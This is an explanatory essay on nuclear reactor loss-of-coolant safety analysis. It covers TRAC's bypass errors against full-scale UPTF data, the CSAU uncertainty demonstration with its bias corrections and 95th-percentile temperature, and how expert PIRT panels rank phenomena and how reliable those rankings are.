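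The engineering company Creare ran bypass tests for the NRC in a 1/15-scale vessel in the 1970s. In *Progress on ECC Bypass Scaling*, Rothe, Crowley and Block (1978) fitted nearly all the existing data from model vessels with one rule, in which steam holds back all the emergency cooling water once a dimensionless measure of the steam's speed reaches about 0.4. They could not say how to extend the rule to a real reactor, and called the available methods "equivocal". The full-size Upper Plenum Test Facility (UPTF) later supplied the full-scale data they lacked.

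Rohatgi and colleagues ran TRAC on tests at four scales and compared how fast water filled the lower plenum in the code and in the experiments. A code-to-experiment ratio above 1 means TRAC delivered water faster than the experiment did, which makes the accident look milder.

| Facility | Scale | Width of downcomer gap | Filling rate, TRAC ÷ measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creare | 1/15 | 13 mm | 1.19 |
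| Battelle Columbus | 2/15 | 31 mm | 1.13 |
| Creare | 1/5 | 38 mm | about 0.7 |
| UPTF | full | 250 mm | 0.50 |

Individual tests at the two smallest scales scattered by nearly 0.4 around those averages, so the evidence that TRAC delivered too much water there is weak. The shortfall at full scale is much clearer. In UPTF's Test 6 the operators injected emergency water against a steady flow of steam, and repeated this at five steam flows:

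| Steam flow (kg/s) | Measured filling rate (kg/s) | TRAC's filling rate (kg/s) | Measured delay (s) | TRAC's delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 644 | 512 | 2 | 7 |
| 200 | 699 | 360 | 7 | 16 |
| 300 | 840 | 199 | 9 | 20 |
| 400 | 419 | 0 | 6 | no delivery |
| 440 | above 0 | 0 | not given | no delivery |

The delay is the time from the start of injection until the lower plenum begins to fill. In the experiment, raising the steam flow from 100 to 300 kg/s did not slow the filling, but in TRAC the same increase cut the filling rate by more than half.

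The probable cause is the flow pattern. In a narrow gap, water runs down the walls as films, or gathers into lumps that bridge the gap. In UPTF it also fell in columns below the cold legs on the unbroken side, which nobody had seen in the smaller vessels. TRAC had no formulas for these patterns.

The group treated this error as a bias because it always went in the same direction at full scale, and they corrected for it separately, using only the UPTF data. They had other reasons not to treat it as an ordinary random error. Averaging over the four scales would have given a ratio of about 0.88, which suggests a modest error and describes neither the small vessels nor the large one. The formulas for bypass also affect one another so strongly that tests of a whole downcomer cannot show how wrong each one is. And Rohatgi and colleagues ruled out any statistical analysis because there were only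 five full-scale runs.

They reasoned that the core heats up almost without cooling until the lower plenum is full. If TRAC takes too long to fill it, the calculated temperature is too high by the extra time multiplied by the rate of heating. They counted refill from the moment the accumulators started, 11.5 seconds after the break in the plant calculation, and divided it into four periods:

- **Complete bypass (11.5 to 17.5 s).** Steam is assumed to hold back all the water until its flow falls to 440 kg/s. Some water got through at that flow in UPTF, so the real period must be shorter. The tests did not show by how much, and the correction was set at zero.
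- **Delay (17.5 to 22.9 s).** Water is on its way down but has not begun to collect. TRAC's delays in three UPTF runs were on average 2.67 times too long, so the real delay should be about 2 seconds, or 3.4 seconds less than calculated.
- **Counter-current flow (22.9 to 23.4 s).** Water falls while steam still rises. TRAC filled the plenum at about half the measured rate, which makes this period 0.24 seconds too long.
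- **No bypass (23.4 to 33.5 s).** The steam has stopped. UPTF had no runs for this case. Extending the trend suggested that TRAC was still 13% too slow, but the correction was again set at zero.

The total is 3.64 seconds. The hottest rod was heating at 5.2 °C per second, so TRAC overstated the reflood peak by about 19 °C (34 °F), which the group subtracted.

Bounding here meant that, where evidence was lacking, Rohatgi and colleagues took no credit for an error that was probably on the safe side. Counting the 13% in the last period would have lowered the temperature by about another 7 °C. The correction for the delay is less strict because it uses an average of three runs, but using the run with the smallest discrepancy would have changed the result by only about 2 °C.

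The emergency water in Test 6 was about 50 °C below boiling and entered at about 1500 kg/s, compared with about 90 °C below boiling and 2500 kg/s in the plant calculation. A larger flow of colder water condenses more steam, so bypass should end even sooner in the plant. Rohatgi and colleagues still wanted more data, especially at high steam flows.

They used the same periods to account for the dissolved nitrogen that TRAC ignored. Nitrogen escaping from the water slows steam condensation and keeps the pressure up, so the accumulators empty more slowly. It also pushes water out of the cold legs and down towards the lower plenum, which speeds refill. They estimated both effects with a separate model of the reactor, partly by bounding calculations, and found that refill would take longer overall. This added 9.9 °C (18 °F) to the reflood peak.

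Full-scale data made step 10 much easier for later users of the method. Carlson said that Framatome played down the question of scale, arguing that its heat-transfer tests had used full-scale fuel assemblies and that it had checked the main flow phenomena against UPTF.

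## How did the demonstration arrive at a temperature with 95% probability, and what does that figure mean?

By the end of step 10, the group had a short list of uncertain parameters, a range for each, and several known errors in TRAC to correct separately. In steps 11 to 14, it combined all of this into one temperature.

### A formula in place of the code (steps 11 and 12)

Step 11 covers uncertainty about the state the reactor would be in when the pipe broke. Fuel pellets vary slightly within manufacturing tolerances and conduct heat differently as they age in the core, so the group estimated how much both effects change fuel conductivity, gap conductance and the peaking factor.

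In step 12 the analyst puts these ranges, and the ranges from the experiments, into the plant model to find how much they change the peak cladding temperature. Varying one parameter at a time isn't enough, because the effect of one parameter can depend on the values of others. For example, the temperature drop across the gap between pellet and cladding is proportional to the rod's power and inversely proportional to the gap conductance. Raising the power by 20% increases the drop by 20%, and lowering the conductance by 20% increases it by 25%. Making both changes increases it by 50%, which is more than the 45% the separate increases add up to. For the 190 °C drop in the earlier example, this interaction adds about 10 °C.

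The group calculated 184 peak temperatures with TRAC. It changed one parameter for 22 of them, two for 98, three for 57 and four for 7. For the blowdown peak, it varied the seven parameters left after step 9: five for the fuel (peaking factor, gap conductance, fuel conductivity, heat transfer at the cladding surface and T_min), the discharge coefficient of the break, and the pump's performance with steam in it.

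Running every combination of three values for each of the seven parameters would have taken 2187 calculations. The parameters form 21 pairs, which 98 points cover fairly well. They also form 35 sets of four, and 7 points are very few for those, so the group was relying on interactions among four parameters being small.

Even 184 points are far too few to show directly how often each temperature would occur. The group therefore fitted a response surface, a simple formula that approximates the code's output. A response surface for two parameters might read

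T ≈ a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + c x₁x₂

where T is the peak temperature, and x₁ and x₂ measure how far each parameter is from its best value. The constant a is the temperature when both parameters are at their best values, b₁ and b₂ give the effect of each parameter alone, and c gives their interaction. The analyst chooses the constants by regression, which makes the formula fit the calculated temperatures as closely as possible. After that, a computer can work out a new temperature almost instantly without running TRAC.

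Steck, Berman and Byers (1980) had already used this approach for the NRC in *Uncertainty Analysis for a PWR Loss-of-Coolant Accident*, which covered the blowdown phase with an older code, RELAP4. They showed that an analyst could study the uncertainty of a reactor accident with a large code and comparatively few calculations.

### Fifty thousand imaginary accidents

The group then used Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picked a random value for each parameter, calculated the peak temperature from the formula, and repeated this 50,000 times, which the group judged enough for the answer to stabilize. The 95th percentile is the temperature that 95% of the results do not exceed.

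Before the computer can pick values at random, someone must decide how likely each value is. The group gave every parameter a uniform distribution, in which all values within the range are equally likely and values outside it are impossible. Boyack and colleagues explained the choice by saying that they had found nothing in the literature to show that the experimental uncertainty of any parameter followed a particular distribution, and that a uniform distribution requires the least prior knowledge.

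The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the result depends on which quantity the analyst treats as uniformly distributed. Suppose gap conductance could be anywhere from 4000 to 12,000 W/(m²·K). If all conductances in that range are equally likely, the middle value is 8000. An analyst could instead work with the gap's thermal resistance, which is one divided by the conductance. If all resistances are equally likely, the middle value corresponds to a conductance of 6000. For a rod producing 30 kW per metre, the two choices give typical pellet temperatures about 50 °C apart, although an analyst making either choice claims to know only the range.

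The ends of the range matter even more. If the true value lies outside the range, no amount of sampling will reveal it.

Drawing 50,000 samples adds almost no error, because the estimated 95th percentile will nearly always fall between the true 94.8th and 95.2nd percentiles of the formula's results. But if the formula fits TRAC badly, the estimate will be wrong however many samples are drawn.

This became a problem when engineers applied CSAU to small breaks. In a small break, the cladding may hardly heat up unless the water level drops below the top of the fuel, and then its temperature rises quickly. A smooth polynomial cannot easily follow such a sudden change. For this case, Prošek and Mavko (2000), in *Response Surface Generation with Optimal Statistical Estimator*, developed an estimator that calculates the temperature for new inputs as a weighted average of the temperatures the code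 has already calculated, with the most weight on the most similar inputs. They found that it gave an adequate response surface for the peak cladding temperature in a small break, while regression did not.

Their approach partly resolves the doubt about whether CSAU could handle small breaks, since the steps still worked once the analyst replaced the fitting technique. But the technique the NRC's group had demonstrated could not simply be carried over to another accident. Many later analysts dropped response surfaces and ran the code itself on sampled inputs, sometimes as few as 59 times.

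### Adding the biases (steps 13 and 14)

For blowdown, the sampling gave a mean of 1162 °F and a 95th percentile of 1447 °F (786 °C). Boyack and colleagues described the second figure as a limit that a TRAC prediction would stay within 95% of the time. Before they could make a claim about a reactor, they still had to account for the errors they had left out of the sampling.

In step 13, CSAU lets the analyst choose how to combine errors, as long as the analyst justifies the choice. For example, two independent errors of 100 °F combine to 200 °F if the analyst adds them, but to 141 °F if the analyst takes the square root of the sum of their squares, on the reasoning that both are unlikely to be at their worst together. The group used the response surface for the sampled parameters and then added the separate biases directly, which is reasonable for errors that always push the temperature in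 a known direction.

There were five of these biases:

- **Hot-channel effects.** TRAC could have modelled conditions around the hottest rods in more detail, but the group decided that this would cost too much.
- **Dissolved nitrogen**, for which TRAC had no model.
- **The Forslund–Rohsenow error**, the programming mistake that made TRAC overstate cooling by steam and droplets.
- **Steam binding.** TRAC did not adequately model how steam carries droplets out of the core.
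- **Emergency-water bypass**, which TRAC exaggerated at full scale.

The table gives the results the group presented in October 1988, fourteen months before its final report. All figures are in °F, and a dash means the bias did not apply.

| | Blowdown peak | First reflood peak | Second reflood peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean from sampling | 1162 | 978 | 758 |
| 95th percentile from sampling | 1447 | 1399 | 1336 |
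| Hot-channel effects | +63 | +25 | −14 |
| Dissolved nitrogen | – | +18 | +18 |
| Forslund–Rohsenow error | +47 | +84 | +160 |
| Steam binding | – | −9 | +106 |
| Emergency-water bypass | – | −34 | −34 |
| Sum of the biases | +110 | +84 | +236 |
| Mean with biases | 1272 | 1062 | 994 |
| 95th percentile with biases | 1557 | 1483 | 1572 |

The columns in the 1988 paper's table add up, and the nitrogen and bypass corrections match the values that Rohatgi and colleagues published in 1990. The paper's text and table disagree on one point. The text places the highest mean temperature, after the biases are included, in reflood, while the table places it in blowdown, at 1272 °F. The sums support the table.

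The highest 95% value is 1572 °F (856 °C), in the second reflood peak, although before the corrections that peak had the lowest mean and the lowest 95th percentile of the three. Uncertainty grows as the accident goes on, with the 95th percentile 285 °F above the mean in blowdown, 421 °F in the first reflood peak and 578 °F in the second. The largest corrections also apply late. The second reflood peak is only 15 °F above the blowdown peak, which is less than most of the individual corrections, so a modest change in any of the larger ones could have made blowdown the limiting phase.

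Boyack and colleagues concluded that the plant had a significant margin under its existing operating conditions. The final figure was 628 °F (349 °C) below the legal limit.

### What the corrections imply about errors nobody found

The five biases cover only the errors that the group knew about. Together, those errors made TRAC's answer for the second reflood peak 236 °F too low, so an analyst who sampled only the code's input parameters would have reported 1336 °F with 95% probability. Sampling could not have exposed these errors, because every sample used the same flawed formulas.

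The group added each bias to the mean and to the 95th percentile as a fixed number, as though it knew the correction exactly. This simplification has a fairly small effect. The spread in the second reflood peak corresponds to a standard deviation of about 350 °F if the distribution is roughly normal. If the total correction had an error with a standard deviation of 80 °F, independent of the other errors, the 95th percentile would rise by only about 15 °F. An error that nobody has noticed is more serious, because its full amount is missing from the total.

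The history of emergency-water bypass gives some reason for concern about such errors, because data from the two smallest vessels alone would have led the group to a correction in the wrong direction. Rohatgi and colleagues called their own estimates, for bypass and nitrogen, a "major exception" in the demonstration because they could use full-scale data. The two largest corrections, for the Forslund–Rohsenow error and steam binding, were made without full-scale data.

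On the other hand, the margin was large. To push the second reflood peak to 2200 °F, undiscovered errors would have had to add more than two and a half times as much as all the known errors combined. That is a good argument for the safety of this plant as it was running in 1988, but a weaker one for the method, because plant owners wanted realistic calculations so they could use some of the margin. If an owner raises the power until the 95th percentile is 2100 °F, an unnoticed error of 100 °F is enough to reach the limit, and the cladding's reaction with steam at that temperature would amplify the error.

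Some later methods try to catch errors of this kind by correcting the code's final output as well as its inputs. Workshop proceedings from the NEA (2013) describe one such method, IMTHUA, whose developers rely on the output correction to cover, at least implicitly, weaknesses in the code's structure that they do not assess one by one. This correction requires relevant measurements of the final quantity, and none exist for a full-size reactor accident.

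### What the 95% refers to

The group put the chance of a peak above 1572 °F at 5% if this particular pipe broke in this particular plant. The chance of exceeding 2200 °F would be much smaller, and the chance of the break happening at all is smaller still, so the figure does not mean that the fuel has a 5% chance of failing. The group gave no separate level of confidence in the 95th percentile, so its claim differs from the 95/95 statements of later analyses.

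The 95% figure is also conditional on the ranges, the uniform distributions, the fitted formula and the five corrections. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that reviews safety questions for the commissioners, disagreed about how far to rely on such a figure. The committee had commented on CSAU in 1987, when the work was about half finished, and studied the completed demonstration in December 1988 and January 1989.

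The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards judged the method favourably in *Code Scaling, Applicability, and Uncertainty (CSAU) Methodology for Determination of Uncertainty* (1989). It said that CSAU should guide the NRC's staff in reviewing plant owners' calculations and serve as a model for methods that the owners and their contractors might develop. It particularly stressed good documentation and auditability, because the calculation is complex and combines quantitative analysis with expert opinion.

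One member, the physicist Harold Lewis, added comments. He did not dispute the rest of the letter but thought his colleagues had been too charitable about how much CSAU revealed about uncertainty. His main point was that "sensitivity is not uncertainty". A sensitivity calculation shows how much the answer changes when an input changes, but not how far the input is likely to be from its true value. If a 1% change in some parameter moves the peak by 3 °F, a range of ±10% gives ±30 °F and ±40% gives ±120 °F. The code's response is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the range the analyst put in.

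In its defence, the group had taken the ranges for several parameters, including break flow and pump behaviour, from differences between TRAC's results and experiments. Lewis had already pointed out that developers adjust a code while comparing it with experiments, which he called "maturing" it. Agreement with those experiments therefore partly reflects the adjustments, and the error under other conditions, including those of a real accident, is unknown. Freezing the code does not undo the adjustments developers have already made.

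The bypass tests at UPTF are the best available check on this argument, since TRAC's formulas for bypass did not come from full-scale data. They support Lewis's central point, because the error at full scale was much larger than the tests at the two smallest scales had suggested. It is somewhat reassuring that the error was on the safe side and that the group found it by following its own steps. But the group found it by running a new comparison at the right scale, not by using the response surface.

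Lewis proposed that a statement of uncertainty should give the chance that the real temperature would be 100 °F higher than the calculated one. CSAU makes it possible to estimate this. If we treat the sampled distributions as roughly normal, the chance of exceeding the mean by more than 100 °F is about 28% for the blowdown peak and 39% for the second reflood peak. Lewis objected that nobody had good grounds to believe numbers like these, and he was right about the parameters whose ranges were poorly known. Later researchers spent years trying to measure those ranges properly.

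Lewis's objection matters less for the use the committee mainly had in mind. A reviewer can learn from a CSAU study whether a vendor has considered bypass, or what data support a heat-transfer formula, even if the final percentile is unreliable. The same reviewer would be wrong to treat the 95% probability attached to 1572 °F as a measured frequency. The committee also agreed with the NRC research office's suggestion to apply the general approach to severe accidents, in which the core is badly damaged. Lewis's objection is stronger there, because full-scale data are even harder to obtain.

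## How do experts rank phenomena, and how reliable are their rankings?

Lewis's objection concerned the ranges that analysts put into the calculation. Before analysts chose those ranges, experts had used the PIRT in step 3 of CSAU to decide which phenomena would get one, and whatever they ranked low mostly dropped out of the analysis. Engineers have since used the same procedure far more often than they have tested it, applying it to fires, electrical explosions, new fuels and new types of reactor, sometimes without a subsequent uncertainty calculation.

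### Building the table

A PIRT starts from a decision, such as which experiments to fund or what a computer code must model. According to NRC's *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table Process*, the agency first defines the technical issue, and a contractor usually reviews the literature. A panel of experts from around the world then brainstorms the phenomena that might cause trouble and ranks them by their significance for safety and how much is known about them.

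The panel needs one scenario and one figure of merit, the quantity by which it judges importance. *Development of a PIRT (Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table)*, by Hanson, Wilson and colleagues, shows how much thought choosing a figure of merit can take. They studied the L-Reactor at Savannah River, which made material for nuclear weapons, and assumed a clean break in one of its six cooling loops. In the first two seconds or so, the flow through some fuel assemblies could become unstable and let the fuel overheat. They considered four figures of merit for this phase. Requiring only that the core keep a coolable shape would have restricted the reactor's power least, but they doubted that enough data would exist to work out the uncertainty. Forbidding any boiling on the fuel surface was supported by plenty of data but was too strict. They chose the point at which significant amounts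 of steam appear in the coolant. This was stricter than they might eventually want, but experiments could determine it.

Next, the panel divides the accident into phases, because a phenomenon can matter in one phase but not in another. In *Ranking Significant Phenomena in Physical Systems*, Dimenna and Larson ranked the phenomena in a loss of feedwater, an accident in which the steam generators stop receiving water. Operators then cool the core by locking open a relief valve and pumping in cold water. In the first ten minutes, while the steam generators boil dry, heat from the core scored 9 on a scale of 1 to 9. In the following hours, decay heat scored 7, and steam formation in the circuit, which was not in the first phase's table, scored 9.

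Within each phase, the panel lists phenomena component by component. It has to separate causes from effects, so it would not list high cladding temperature, for example, as a cause of itself. The experts then rate each phenomenon's influence on the figure of merit. Early tables included only this rating, but later panels also rated how well each phenomenon is understood, and sometimes how well existing codes can predict it. The experts write down their reasons as they go.

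The table below is an invented example for a large break in a cold leg, with peak cladding temperature as the figure of merit. The ratings roughly fit what engineers knew before the full-scale tests at UPTF.

| Phase | Component | Phenomenon | Importance | Knowledge | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blowdown | Fuel rod | Stored heat reaches the cladding | High | High | Vary it over its measured range |
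| Blowdown | Fuel rod | Heat crosses the cladding itself | Low | High | Fix it at its best value |
| Refill | Downcomer | Steam sweeps emergency water out of the break | High | Low | Pay for larger tests |
| Reflood | Steam generator | Droplets boil and slow the incoming water | High | Medium | Check the code against integral tests |
| Reflood | Upper plenum | Droplets settle out of the steam | Medium | Low | Bound the effect with a simple calculation |

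A sponsor who could fund only one experiment would choose the downcomer. A ranking by importance alone would not single out the downcomer, because stored heat and steam binding would rank equally high.

Analysts also have to choose a cutoff score for the phenomena they treat as dominant. For the L-Reactor, Hanson and colleagues included every phenomenon that scored 5 or more, about 27% of the total. A cutoff of 7, the bottom of their "high" band, would have included only about half as many.

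### Ranking by pairs

Few people can rank forty phenomena at once. The 1989 CSAU experts used the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), a method developed by the mathematician Thomas Saaty that breaks ranking into comparisons between two items at a time.

Dimenna and Larson explained the arithmetic using the example of a car buyer who cares about price, comfort and dealer service. The buyer scores each pair of criteria from 1 (equally important) to 5 (absolutely more important). Each row below gives the importance of one criterion relative to the others.

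| | Price | Comfort | Service | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.63 |
| Comfort | 1/4 | 1 | 2 | 0.22 |
| Service | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.15 |

For three items, the weights can be worked out on a calculator. Each weight is the cube root of the product of the numbers in its row, divided by the sum of the three cube roots. The price row gives 1 × 4 × 3 = 12, which has a cube root of 2.29. The other roots are 0.79 and 0.55, so the sum is 3.63 and the weight for price is 2.29 ÷ 3.63 = 0.63. For larger tables, a computer finds the principal eigenvector of the matrix, which gives the same weights when there are three items.

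The buyer's judgements in this example are inconsistent. If price matters four times as much as comfort, and comfort twice as much as service, price should matter eight times as much as service, but the buyer said three. AHP allows some inconsistency and measures it against that of a table filled in at random. The buyer's inconsistency is about a tenth of the random level, which is roughly the usual limit. Panels that exceed the limit reconsider their judgements. The test checks only whether judgements are consistent with each other, so an expert who is consistently wrong can get a perfect score.

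The numbers attached to the words also affect the answer. In the buyer's table, 4 stands for "demonstrated importance". On the scale of 1 to 9 that Saaty recommended, the same phrase becomes 7, and the other two judgements change from 3 to 5 and from 2 to 3. The weight of price then rises from 0.63 to 0.74, although the buyer's opinions are the same. Dimenna and Larson carried the example through to a choice among three cars. Car A ranked first on both scales, with 0.43 on the shorter one and 0.53 on the longer one. Cars B and C swapped places, going from 0.29 and 0.28 to 0.23 and 0.24. The swap hardly matters, because the scores are too close to rank one car above the other. The more serious effect is that the longer scale tends to shrink the weights of items of medium or low importance, and a panel may drop those from its analysis.

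Goossens and Cooke noted in *Expert judgement* that twenty items need 190 pairwise comparisons, and forty need 780. A hierarchy reduces the work. If the forty phenomena belong to eight components with five each, the experts need 28 comparisons between components and 80 within them, 108 in all. The method then multiplies each phenomenon's weight by the weight of its component. Dimenna and Larson thought that building the hierarchy was perhaps the hardest part, because it affects the result and there is no set way to do it. In their view, the method adds information only by making analysts consider interactions they might otherwise neglect, and it leaves a record of each decision that others can check.

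### Different panels, different questions

Two of the later panels had similar designs. *A Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT) Exercise for Nuclear Power Plant* (Olivier and Nowlen, 2008) reports on seven fire scientists who considered how well computer models predict fires in nuclear plants. *An International Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT) Expert Elicitation Exercise* (Hamburger, 2018) does the same for six specialists in high-energy arcing faults. In these faults, a very large current jumps between electrical conductors, causes an explosion and often starts fires.

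Idaho National Laboratory's *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Technique (PIRT) Panel Meeting Summary Report* summarises a broader exercise that the NRC and the Department of Energy ran for a planned gas-cooled reactor. *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Technique (PIRT) Exercise for Ranking Low-Power Shutdown Plant* (Coles, Short and colleagues, 2020) applies the procedure to a task that had little to do with physical phenomena.

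| Exercise | What the experts ranked | How they judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Fire models | Phenomena in several fire scenarios | A figure of merit for each scenario, such as the time until operators must leave the control room; also knowledge and adequacy of models |
| Arcing faults | Phenomena in three scenarios | As for fire models |
| Gas-cooled reactor | Phenomena in five subject areas, from graphite to the production of hydrogen | Importance and knowledge |
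| Shutdown states | Operating states of a plant that is shut down or at low power, types of outage, and hazards | Importance to the risk of damaging fuel in the reactor vessel |

Each produced results a sponsor could use. The fire panel identified areas where models needed work. The arcing-fault panel gave an international working group a list of priorities for its second series of experiments. The gas-cooled reactor exercise assessed what research the NRC would need for licensing. The shutdown panel's task was the most immediate, because the NRC's risk analysts lacked the resources to model every kind of outage and needed to know which to include.

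It is harder to tell how far these lists changed what researchers did, since a sponsor that commissions a ranking has usually already decided to study the subject. The clearest link is for chromium-coated fuel cladding. A panel met in April 2019 and finished its report in June, and the NRC called the exercise instrumental in developing its interim guidance for staff who review such fuel. This is the sponsor's own account, and it shows that the ranking was useful, not that it was correct.

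### Three panels rank the same accident

In the best published test of reliability, Hanson and colleagues had three panels separately rank the phenomena in the same L-Reactor accident. The first panel had members from universities, national laboratories and industry, the second consisted of senior analysts at the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory, and the third of staff from the Savannah River Laboratory. The first panel then compared the three rankings and settled the differences with the other two. Hanson and colleagues counted a difference as significant unless the scores fell in the same band (low, medium or high) or were within one point of each other.

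Some of the scores were far apart:

| Phenomenon (first phase) | Outside panel | Idaho | Savannah River | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water flashing to steam in the fuel assemblies | 8 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Pressure distribution in the water plenum above the core | 5 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Flow in the channels that hold control rods | 2 | – | 9 | 2 |
| Gas dissolved in the water | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The disagreement about flashing was over physics. Savannah River's panel thought water was unlikely to flash so early in the accident, but it agreed to the high score until someone could confirm this. The other large gaps had different causes. Idaho's analysts admitted that trouble with a computer code in another task had unduly influenced their 9 for pressure distribution. Savannah River's 9 for the control-rod channels came from a misunderstanding. The panel had given high scores to anything that occurred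 in many components, when it should have judged importance within one component and left the rest to AHP.

Simple averaging would have hidden both kinds of problem. Flashing would have averaged 6.7, which is medium. Flow in the control-rod channels would have averaged 5.5, enough to make it one of the dominant phenomena because of a mistake about the instructions. When discussion didn't settle a disagreement, Hanson and colleagues kept the disputed phenomenon and used the highest score anyone had given it. This rule is sensible because ranking a phenomenon too high costs research money, while ranking it too low can remove it from the safety analysis altogether.

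The panels also differed in what they listed. The published comparison for the first phase has about 28 entries, and only three have a score from every panel. Some scores are missing because a panel had not thought of the phenomenon, and others because it had counted the phenomenon under another heading, so the gaps overstate the disagreement. But only one panel scored the primary flow pattern in the water plenum, at 6, and that phenomenon ended up among the dominant ones. A different panel working alone might not have given it a separate entry.

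The differences show that the panels did not copy each other. Hanson and colleagues also took them as proof that the panels were independent, but the panels shared plant data, test results and computer simulations, and three of the seven members of the outside panel worked at the Idaho laboratory that supplied the second panel. An error in the shared material could have misled all three panels in the same way, and comparing them would not reveal it. One of the panels also settled the disputes in which it was involved.

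Hanson and colleagues gave no overall measure of agreement, and a simple count can be misleading. Suppose two panels each rate 6 of 20 phenomena as high, but only 2 of the 6 are the same. Their totals match exactly. They even agree on 12 of the 20 phenomena, the 2 that both rate high and the 10 that neither does. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for the agreement that would arise by luck:

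κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement is 12/20, or 0.60. Two panels that each picked 6 phenomena at random would agree, on average, on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58 of the list. So κ is 0.02/0.42, or about 0.05, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If the panels shared 5 of their 6 high ratings, κ would be 0.76. The number of high ratings is the same in both cases, but in the first the panels would send their sponsors to study largely different phenomena.

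### Checking rankings against calculations

Sensitivity calculations with an accident code offer another check on the experts' order. International comparisons of uncertainty methods have produced rankings of this kind.

Yurko and Buongiorno (2011), in *Quantitative Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (QPIRT) for Reactor Safety Analysis*, went further. They argued that when the aim is to carry uncertainty through a code, analysts should rank processes as the code "views" them, not as experts do. Their method, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has three stages, which Buongiorno and Yurko, in *Quantitative Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (QPIRT) for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, demonstrated on a total loss of feedwater with the code RELAP5:

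1. The analyst evaluates the code's governing equations at their ordinary values to find which physical processes dominate. This is quick, because it does not require many full runs.
2. For each dominant process, the analyst examines the formulas behind it and picks out the parameters that contribute most to the uncertainty.
3. A statistical test removes any parameters that turn out not to matter much.

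This replaces the experts' ranking for that purpose but does not test it. Comparing such a ranking with the one that Dimenna and Larson made for a similar accident would be a test, if the plants and definitions could be matched.

Even then, a mismatch would not prove the experts wrong, because they are supposed to rank what happens in the reactor, while a computed ranking covers only what the programmers put into the code. Hanson and colleagues told their panels to ignore what any code did, which is why Idaho's analysts lowered their score for pressure distribution. Varying TRAC's inputs could never have shown that dissolved nitrogen mattered, because the code had no model for it. The 1989 experts were right to put nitrogen on their short list, although the small correction it needed suggests that they ranked it too high.

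Computed rankings can also mislead about phenomena that the code does model. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory considered ranking the influences on peak cladding temperature by correlation coefficients, as an alternative to a PIRT. The ordinary correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, but the highest temperature can occur at a middle value of break flow. The correlation between break flow and temperature could then be close to zero even though break flow strongly affects the temperature.

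Different methods of calculation don't fully agree either. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) tests several sensitivity measures on a river-flow model with six parameters. For one of the model's outputs, Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when they show no common order, was only 0.59. But every method gave the same parameter a score of at least 0.97 and the other five no more than 0.02, so the disagreement was about the order of five parameters that had almost no effect. An agreement coefficient over a whole PIRT could be low for the same reason, so it makes more sense to measure agreement on the high ratings.

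### What panels miss

An omitted phenomenon is harder to catch than a wrong score because reviewers have no entry to question. The arcing-fault programme shows how one can be found. Before the panel met, an international group ran 26 full-scale experiments on equipment that the participating countries had donated, some of which contained aluminium. When an arc formed near the aluminium, the energy release could be many times greater, and the explosions destroyed most of the instruments. No one had seen this in a plant, and existing models predicted much less damage. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called the discovery serendipitous (NRC, 2019).

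The panel met after the tests and could use the result, so this was not a failure on its part. But if the six experts had met before the tests, they would have had only the models and the plant records to go on. A PIRT gathers what specialists already know, so a surprise of this kind has to come from an experiment or an accident. The best evidence of how often panels miss a phenomenon would be cases in which a later accident revealed one that a panel had omitted. The published studies of these panels report no such cases, but that is little reassurance, because severe accidents are rare and few sponsors go back to check an old table.

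### Where the judgements go wrong

The committee rated the arcing-fault exercise 5.3 out of 10 overall, where 5 means satisfactory, but gave it only 3 for its treatment of uncertainty. It found that the report neither defined the ratings nor gave guidance on how to judge risk. It also noticed that the scoring formula gave "unknown" a lower value than "low", so an expert who admitted not understanding a phenomenon pushed it down the list. Yet the main reason to hold such an exercise is to find important phenomena that no one understands.

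On some phenomena, the experts' ratings ranged from low to high, and nothing in the report showed that they had discussed why. The committee thought that the facilitator should have looked into these cases. Experts who disagree that much often have different information or are picturing different situations. While working on the report, one reviewer scored an item 8 and another scored it 2 because they had included different issues under the same heading. Once they agreed on what to count, their scores moved closer together. The misread instructions at the L-Reactor were the same kind of problem.

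Clear definitions do not help with every bias. In anchoring, people stay too close to the first number they hear or think of. If the chair opens by rating break flow a 9, the others may hesitate to go below 7. A senior or forceful member can also sway the others without giving a number. Experts can lean too heavily on their own experience, and the committee pointed out that someone who has not seen an event in 20 years may conclude that it cannot happen. Experts who trained together or worked on the same code may share a blind spot, in which case their agreement proves little.

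Independent ratings protect against the first two problems, since experts can't defer to a score they haven't heard. The committee credited the arcing-fault experts' diversity, and their working mostly apart, with preventing groupthink. Written reasons let someone else find out that a score of 9 came from a faulty code or a misread instruction, though they don't make the expert's initial judgement more accurate.

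Researchers disagree about how much discussion helps. Goossens and Cooke cited a 1999 review by Clemen and Winkler, which found that a group usually does better than its average member but often worse than its best. Methods that rely on discussion seemed to give worse results than simple mathematical combination of separate judgements. Goossens and Cooke therefore preferred to question experts individually and combine their answers by formula. In the L-Reactor case, however, it took discussion to expose the misunderstandings. The two findings are compatible if a panel discusses definitions and data first, rates in private, and then discusses the large gaps between ratings. No one seems to have tested that sequence directly on a PIRT.

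### The regulator's guidance and a small pilot

*Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (Xing and Morrow, 2024), published as NUREG-2255, is the NRC's general advice on using expert judgement, both in PIRTs and to estimate numbers. It defines the goal as representing the "center, body, and range" of the technical community's views. A PIRT panel usually aims instead to agree on one score for each phenomenon. A final score of 6 could mean that everyone said 6, or that half said 9 and half said 3, and only the individual scores would show which.

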